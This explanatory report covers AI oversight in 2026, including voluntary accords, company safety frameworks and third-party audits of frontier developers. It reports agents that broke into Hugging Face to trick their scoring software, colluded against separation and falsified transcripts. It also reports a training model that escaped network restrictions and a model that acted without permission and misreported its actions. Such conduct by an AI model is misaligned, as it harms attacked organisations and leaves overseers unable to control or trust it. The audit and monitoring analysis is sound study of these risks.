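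Each signatory promised four layers of checks. If a model in training starts probing a network it was never supposed to reach, the company's internal controls should detect this. An internal team should make sure that the detection works, and fix it if it doesn't. An independent external auditor or evaluator should examine the arrangements, and an independent board committee should oversee the people doing the checking. In MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, Bill Wright of the storage company Everpure said that organisations already manage financial and cybersecurity risks this way.

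The accord is broader than the June order in some respects. It covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, and the companies must monitor their models during training and after release. But the government learns much less from it, because the accord mostly produces information for the companies' own managers and boards, while the order lets officials run their own tests on the models.

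The signed text set no deadlines, no common audit standard and no penalty for breaking a promise, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". It named no auditor and did not require companies to publish the results. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors, have them apply six different standards and publish nothing, all without breaking their promises. The four layers have each company policing itself, not the companies "policing each other" as Trump said, although the executives did pledge to meet regularly to agree on best practices.

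Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, compared the accord with the promises that many of the same companies made to Biden in July 2023. He found that it goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work, with the power to blow the whistle. The idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which appoints the inspectors it sends to nuclear sites, whereas the AI companies hire the outside experts themselves.

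Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 promises and has since consulted for Anthropic and other companies, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew voluntary pledges would not be enough, so it also issued its executive order. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, is more optimistic about self-regulation. He argues in *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) that it can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require the government to be involved.

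### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, is responsible for following up. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, who runs research at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The Force coordinates agencies and makes recommendations to Trump. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it had no lasting strategy backed by Congress.

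An incident at Anthropic prompted the Force's first "action". A model that the company was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The Force told AI companies to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report one.

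At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted its charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The Force also plans to set up a way for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The White House said members discussed no new laws or rules (NDTV, *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*), but the charter reportedly proposes examining whether the law should require companies to give these warnings.

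Its leaders have different ideas about how much to rely on the companies. Clayton expects oversight to develop through dialogue, and has pointed to how financial regulators manage risk. Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government could still verify the results and take enforcement action. He said officials would not just take the companies' word that they had tested their models properly, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The accord does not give officials a right of verification.

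In November the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton's. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the department's task force focuses on foreign states, criminal groups and fraudsters who might compromise or misuse American AI, rather than on how developers test their models.

The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reported that on 2 December the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA disclosed that American developers had told them about discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no "immediate and widespread threat". Developers can evidently give the government important information without a legal order. The agencies did not reveal which systems were affected, so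 the public has to trust their assessment.

Members of the Force met the six signatories the next day and agreed on the dates missing from the accord. CNA's report on the White House statement gives the following schedule.

| Date | What the signatories agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
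| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's reporters as saying the meeting added "heft" to the accord. The meeting does make failure easier to spot, because a company without an auditor on 1 January will clearly have missed the deadline. But an auditor hired on the last permitted day would have only a month to understand how a frontier developer works before the committee is due to review compliance. The minimum standards may also come into force on the day the committee meets, so there would be no record of whether the company had followed them. And because the standards are "internal", they could differ between companies.

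The Force has until 12 February 2027, 120 days from the adoption of its charter, to report to Trump. By then it could consider the first auditors' findings, if the companies choose to share them.

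## Why do developers accept voluntary oversight, and do they keep their commitments?

The companies that signed the White House Accord can miss all of those deadlines without breaking a law, and a developer that refuses a government test pays no fine. Even so, all five major American developers have agreed to let CAISI test their models. Their reasons for cooperating also help predict which promises they will keep.

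### What a developer gains and loses

Developers accept voluntary oversight partly for the technical help. Government testers may know from classified work how a real attack on a network unfolds, or which steps in making a weapon are hardest, and a company can't easily hire people with that knowledge. Cooperation also improves the developer's standing with the federal government, which is a large customer, and gives it something to show a bank or hospital that is nervous about using its model. The developer may also hope that officials who already know the model will be less likely to restrict it.

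Influence over later rules could be worth more to developers than any of this. Announcing a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had always hoped such policies would become industry standards or inform laws, and it counts this as a success. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them. A company whose own practice becomes law already mostly complies, while its competitors may have a lot to change.

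In return, the developer gives up time, some secrecy and some control over the findings. Developers seem especially reluctant to give up control. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on whether they had promised to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, and all twelve scored zero.

### Does it pay to wait 30 days?

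A simple calculation shows how large the gains must be. It is only an illustration, since nobody outside the companies knows the real values. Suppose a new model earns *R* a day, so that waiting the full 30 days for a government review costs 30*R*. If the developer declines the review, there is a probability *p* that the government suspends the model for 18 days, as long as the suspension Anthropic went through in June 2026. The suspension costs 18*R*, plus other harm *H*, such as lost contracts and customers who leave for a more dependable supplier. Cooperation pays when

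*p*(18*R* + *H*) > 30*R*

| Probability of a suspension after declining | Other harm needed before cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 12*R* |
| 50% | More than 42*R* |
| 25% | More than 102*R* |
| 10% | More than 282*R* |

Even if suspension is certain, it costs the developer only 18 days of revenue, less than the 30 days it loses by waiting, so suspension alone never justifies the full wait. Reputation, contracts and the fear of something worse have to make up the difference. If the probability of suspension is 50%, they must be worth six weeks of the model's revenue.

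The calculation assumes that cooperation removes the risk of an order, which probably overstates the benefit of cooperating. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before it went offline. If a developer that cooperates still faces a probability *q* of a suspension, cooperation is worthwhile only when (*p* − *q*)(18*R* + *H*) exceeds 30*R*. With *p* at 50% and *q* at 20%, the other harm, *H*, would have to exceed 82*R*, nearly twice the earlier threshold.

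The wait may also cost less than 30*R*. If the review overlapped with launch preparations and delayed the launch by less than nine days, a 50% chance of suspension would justify the wait, even with no other harm. A government that wants more cooperation could therefore test faster instead of making bigger threats.

### The promises of 2023

Companies' promises to Biden's White House have the longest record. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They then checked each of the sixteen signatories against these indicators, using evidence the company had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 76%, and the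 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, not necessarily that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises was about publishing information, so a company that keeps its security arrangements secret for good reasons gets the same score as a company with none. In other ways the scoring was generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

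The differences between promises are more informative than the averages. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Such reports also advertise the models. All sixteen also met the promise to join a forum for sharing safety information, because membership of one government consortium was enough. The average score for labeling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, but half of the companies had nothing to label because they didn't make models that produce either.

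Scores were much lower on the more demanding promises. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned through their testing agreements. Google and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements and would probably earn it now. The lowest average score was for the promise to protect model weights from theft, reported as 17% in the study's abstract and 22.9% in its main text. The difference appears to come from Palantir, which is scored as zero in the lower figure and given full marks in the higher one. Strong security is expensive and slows researchers' work, but companies also have a better excuse for saying little about security than about any other subject.

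None of this shows that the promises changed what companies did. The early signatories may have scored well because they already followed these practices, as Wang and colleagues suspect.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework. The signatories agreed to release details of their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Shortly after that summit, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the sixteen original signatories had not met every part of the promise. It named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI among them. In May, Wiggers (2025) reported in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* that xAI had published a draft in February but missed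 its own deadline for the final version.

Four more companies had joined by December 2025. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by then, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies. This matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

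Only twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, but these included the five major American developers, and a missing framework matters less at a company whose models are well behind theirs. The contents of the frameworks are a bigger problem. The Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models covered both development and release, but METR found conditions for halting a release in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting development in eight, and both in only six.

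Even these conditions often leave the company free to carry on. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, and companies weakened some of them in revisions. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped its commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" throughout. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. A company may do more than its framework says, but *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks at all.

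### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free, without a safety report. Google said on 3 April that it considered the release "experimental", according to PauseAI, an activist group that campaigned against it. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) then reported that critics thought Google had broken both its 2023 and its Seoul promises. Google published a short report about a month after the release. According to PauseAI's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, the report lacked any substantive detail about outside testing. Sixty British lawmakers had signed the letter by late August (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

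A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its commitments and that UK AISI and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. But Google also said it gave UK AISI the model only after releasing it, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

Google probably did not breach the Seoul commitments by giving UK AISI late access, because they call for outside evaluators only "as appropriate". The missing report is harder to defend, because in 2023 Google had promised to report publicly on the capabilities and limitations of models more powerful than any then available, and it was advertising Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. Calling the release experimental did not reduce the risk, because anyone could use the model. Google's best defence is that the promises seem to have set no date for the report, and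 the lawmakers asked the company in their letter to commit to a timeline.

A developer that has already run the tests can write a safety report with little extra work, but delaying a launch until the report is ready is a greater burden. This may be why Google published the report, but late.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

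Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The policy now separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The company also publishes goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress towards them. It publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in certain circumstances, but none of its models met the conditions when the policy came out.

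Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. Third, the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

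An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

Critics saw this as a breach of trust. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, readers argued over a sceptic's remark that he would feel "pretty betrayed" if he had ever believed in the policy. The board member's image also supports the critics. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected to want to steer towards the Sirens later. Similarly, a pledge to pause matters only when a company would prefer to carry on. Competition is the most obvious reason it would, and competitors were already racing when Anthropic made the pledge.

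Anthropic reasonably answers that if one careful company stops, less careful companies take the lead and the world may be no safer. But this is an argument for a pause that binds every company, and a company can't create one by revising its own policy. If every developer's restraint depends on what its competitors do, one company that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to lower theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also raises this danger, and it credits Anthropic with explaining its change at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done.

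Anthropic kept the part of its policy that it could afford. In May 2025 it activated the safeguards for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, including filters on users' questions and the model's answers, and said it had done so "at reasonable costs". It never broke its pledge to pause, but it withdrew the pledge before the more demanding levels could test it, so nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it.

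### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had early evidence that its Astra model might reach its safety framework's "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

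This is the clearest case of a developer keeping a published commitment even though it required a real sacrifice. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models at the Critical level even during development, as METR had noted in December 2025. OpenAI acted on preliminary evidence, although it could have waited for proof. However, a company whose models have just attacked another company would have strong reasons to stop and fix its security even without a framework.

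On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no internet access got around the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's new monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary is false. Unless OpenAI put this alert in a less serious category, its staff appear to have missed that limit by around two hours. OpenAI then stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them and using them with tools until it had better safeguards.

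Days later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI's published framework probably did not require this decision. It tracks the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a model doesn't cross the threshold for any of these simply by misreporting its actions. The decision also made commercial sense, since few customers would want an assistant that acts without permission and then misreports what it did.

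OpenAI's loss is hard to estimate, but it was smaller than the loss of a whole model. The company had released two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before and said that more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. It also planned to train later GPT-6 models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

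OpenAI was also under outside pressure when it took this step. Florida was seeking a preliminary injunction against the company, and the state's attorney general wanted to stop it from developing new models without additional safeguards, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). The week before, Australia's prime minister had revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached at least one government website. OpenAI apologised the day after news of the shelved model broke, and said its models had accessed four such websites without authorisation.

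## What does a third-party audit of a frontier developer examine?

Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke its own 30-minute rule after the September 2026 alert, because they can't see the company's records. A third-party auditor could read the log, ask who classified the alert, and publish an opinion on whether the company followed its procedure.

### From a claim to a published opinion

An audit needs a claim that someone could show to be false. An auditor can check "we ran every test in our framework before release", but "our model is safe" is too vague. The auditor and the developer then agree on what the auditor may see and on the scope, which might be one model, the filters around it, the security of the weights or the way managers decide on a release. After the tests and interviews, the auditor writes an opinion. The developer corrects factual errors and asks for secrets to be blacked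 out before the auditor publishes it. A good audit also includes a return visit to check whether the developer fixed the problems.

Most of these steps appear in a review that METR (2026) published in May. Anthropic had claimed there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed only the section of Anthropic's risk report that made this argument, and Anthropic gave METR nonpublic supporting material.

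METR agreed with the claim but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could do all of that research itself. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

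METR agreed with Anthropic, but it also published its original review alongside an updated one that covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. If METR had published only the update, readers might have thought that Anthropic got it right the first time. METR had also reviewed two versions of an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the later version generally presented its evidence clearly.

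Reviewing a developer's own argument is relatively quick and makes the developer write down its reasons. However, the reviewer starts from the dangers the developer thought of.

### Capabilities, safeguards, promises and internal use

An audit of a model's *capabilities* tests whether the model can do something that the developer says it can't. UK AISI's practice networks and METR's time horizons are examples. Both have a weakness that Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, described in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it was very difficult to make sure that the results show much beyond the test's specific settings.

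An audit of *safeguards* tests whether the protections around a model hold up under attack. Government testers have done some of the best-documented work of this kind. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, then found an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both weaknesses within one business day, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, using non-public versions of the models with some protections removed. It also saw OpenAI's internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It submitted more than a dozen reports, which led to changes in policy enforcement,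 engineering and training.

Finding and fixing a dozen weaknesses makes a product safer but doesn't show how many remain. It also provides little evidence of whether the company kept the promises in its safety framework, which a *compliance* review examines. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. By May 2025, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

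In a compliance review, the auditor relies mostly on the release checklist, the record of who approved the release, and interviews with the people involved. Reviewers and companies must also agree on how a breach should affect development and release, and when the review should happen. If the review finishes after launch, it can establish that the company broke its rules, but customers will already have the model.

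An audit of *internal use* examines what unreleased models do inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR tested internal models, could read their chains of thought and reviewed non-public evidence about how the companies control their AI agents. It asked what harmful actions the agents could take, why they might try and whether they would have the opportunity. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control.

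Tests before release can entirely miss the danger from models that a developer does not plan to release. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, about 95% of them were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

### What the assurance levels mean

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels (AALs) that let readers distinguish a three-week check from a much deeper one. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it. The researchers stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain.

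| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can see | What the audit can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
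| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's inner workings; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff in several departments | Sloppy work; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model; any process, decision or relevant employee | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
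| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at AAL-1. They counted METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first audits to reach it. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier. In their view, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only if significant investment began soon.

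At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively lying. At AAL-3, the auditor stops assuming this. The assumption may be acceptable for a bank choosing a chatbot, but it would not be enough for two rival governments that had agreed to limit training, so AAL-4 borrows from arms-control inspections.

A higher level also protects against what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, where an auditor is right about the thing examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company. For example, METR's May review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic already had the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. A reader who took the review as a verdict on Anthropic's riskiest model would have been mistaken. The same error can occur if a developer loosens a filter the week after an audit, because the auditor's opinion no longer describes the current product.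 A company can also protect its public product well but store the model's weights carelessly, and a thief could then run the model without the filters the auditor tested.

### One claim at five levels of access

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger security for any model that, with its safeguards removed, can solve at least 20% of a set of 50 network-attack exercises. The developer claims that its new model is below this threshold. The numbers here are invented, and the ranges come from the same Wilson formula as the range for Claude Mythos Preview.

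| What the auditor can use | Exercises solved | 95% interval | Is the model below 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's report | 3 of 50 (6%) | 2% to 16% | Yes, if the report is accurate |
| The public version, through an API | 4 of 50 (8%) | 3% to 19% | Yes for the public version, which refused 25 exercises |
| A version without safeguards | 9 of 50 (18%) | 10% to 31% | Unclear |
| The developer's test logs, and permission to rerun the tests | 17 of 50 (34%) | 22% to 48% | No |
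| The training data | 7 of 40 (18%) | 9% to 32% | Unclear again |

An auditor who only reads the developer's report can confirm only that the developer's numbers support its claim. Testing the public version of the model also seems to support the claim, but half the exercises measured the model's willingness to help rather than its ability. Without safeguards, the model solves 18% of the exercises, which is below the threshold, but the confidence interval extends well above it.

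The auditor then sees in the logs that the developer stopped each attempt after an hour, often while the model was still making progress. The auditor reruns the exercises with a longer limit, and the model solves 17 of them. The claim now looks false. But more access can also help the developer. The training data contains ten of the exercises with their solutions, and the model solved all ten. Without those ten, it solved 7 of 40, so the auditor needs new exercises before reaching a verdict.

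Finally, the auditor interviews an engineer, who mentions that her team has been using a newer model for a month and that nobody has tested it. The original claim may still be true, but it's about the older model. The auditor would not have learned about the newer model by running more tests on the older one.

With access to the weights, the auditor could also train the model further to see what someone who stole it might get it to do, or examine its inner workings for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. The auditor could also confirm that the model under test is the one customers use. An auditor with only API access usually has to trust the developer about that.

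Developers have some good reasons to resist giving auditors the weights and training records. An auditor could leak the company's most valuable secrets or lose them to a hacker. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises or on computers the developer monitors, as is done in other industries when one company inspects another before a merger.

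### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face gave outsiders a chance to examine a real incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work that Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, did on OpenAI's premises. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI set the period, from 26 June to 13 July.

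The investigators had planned to stay for two days but returned twice because the data had gaps. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a sample could easily leave out agents that knew about the attack but took no part in it. On the last visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by whether the agent had used the shared message board. The investigators traced 100 random messages to their senders and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The return visits made the findings much more reliable, but the investigators could make them only because OpenAI invited them back.

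Wijk and colleagues used this access and interviews with nine OpenAI researchers to establish that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the software that scored their test worked so that they could trick it.

The agreement did not cover how training had produced this behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the investigators could not answer either question. It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigation was also limited by its dates. OpenAI had said elsewhere that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July, but the investigators examined neither.

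They also couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to be able to run the models and analyse the training data, which would have helped explain why the agents behaved this way.

The investigators could not read all the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. Relying on this model was a serious problem because copies of it made up about 5% of the attacking agents, but the investigators could not have done the work in six days without AI. Wijk and colleagues said they could not rule out that the model had misled them, and that its mistakes were often hard to spot. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

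OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. The investigators stated that, apart from the removals they noted, it had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One noted removal concerned how the main model had been trained and used, the kind of detail other researchers would need to explain its behaviour.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more time at Anthropic later that year, spending about 11 weeks with internal data. Its review, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company shared test scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers.

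The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The newest models behind these findings were for internal use only, so an auditor limited to public models would have had much weaker evidence of the acceleration.

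This review comes closer to AAL-2 in length and access than METR's earlier reviews, though it covered one question rather than the company's practices as a whole. Anthropic also redacted a lot. This limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR said the missing passages included some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

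McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drove the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a better reason for redacting than avoiding embarrassment, but the public still has to trust METR on the points that matter most. A second auditor with the same access could check METR's reasoning without revealing the secrets to competitors.

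The review also raised a question about Anthropic's compliance with its own safety framework. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the Hugging Face investigators, read her colleagues' report alongside the framework and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the framework's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of research. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the framework. Anthropic can interpret the threshold itself until a compliance reviewer settles what it means.

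### The pledges to embed evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". An embedded evaluator can watch training and ask about decisions while people still remember them. An outside tester usually arrives shortly before a release.

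Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. Accenture is already a business partner of Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, which matters for its independence. In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees would get access similar to that of its own risk-assessment team. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic staff may share almost everything with them except user data, legal matters and details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in narrow categories set in advance. This arrangement is stronger than the one at OpenAI in August, because METR knows the categories and can tell when Anthropic goes beyond them.

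OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models might covertly work against OpenAI's intentions.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
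- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed, and check whether OpenAI's monitoring can detect it. The two sides were still discussing the scope of the second task.
- Transluce will assess whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are sufficient. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide on a release.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that models have not tried to undermine them during internal use. The evaluators need training records to check the first of these claims and logs of internal use to check the second, so API access would not be enough for either.

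OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If someone else gets in touch, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

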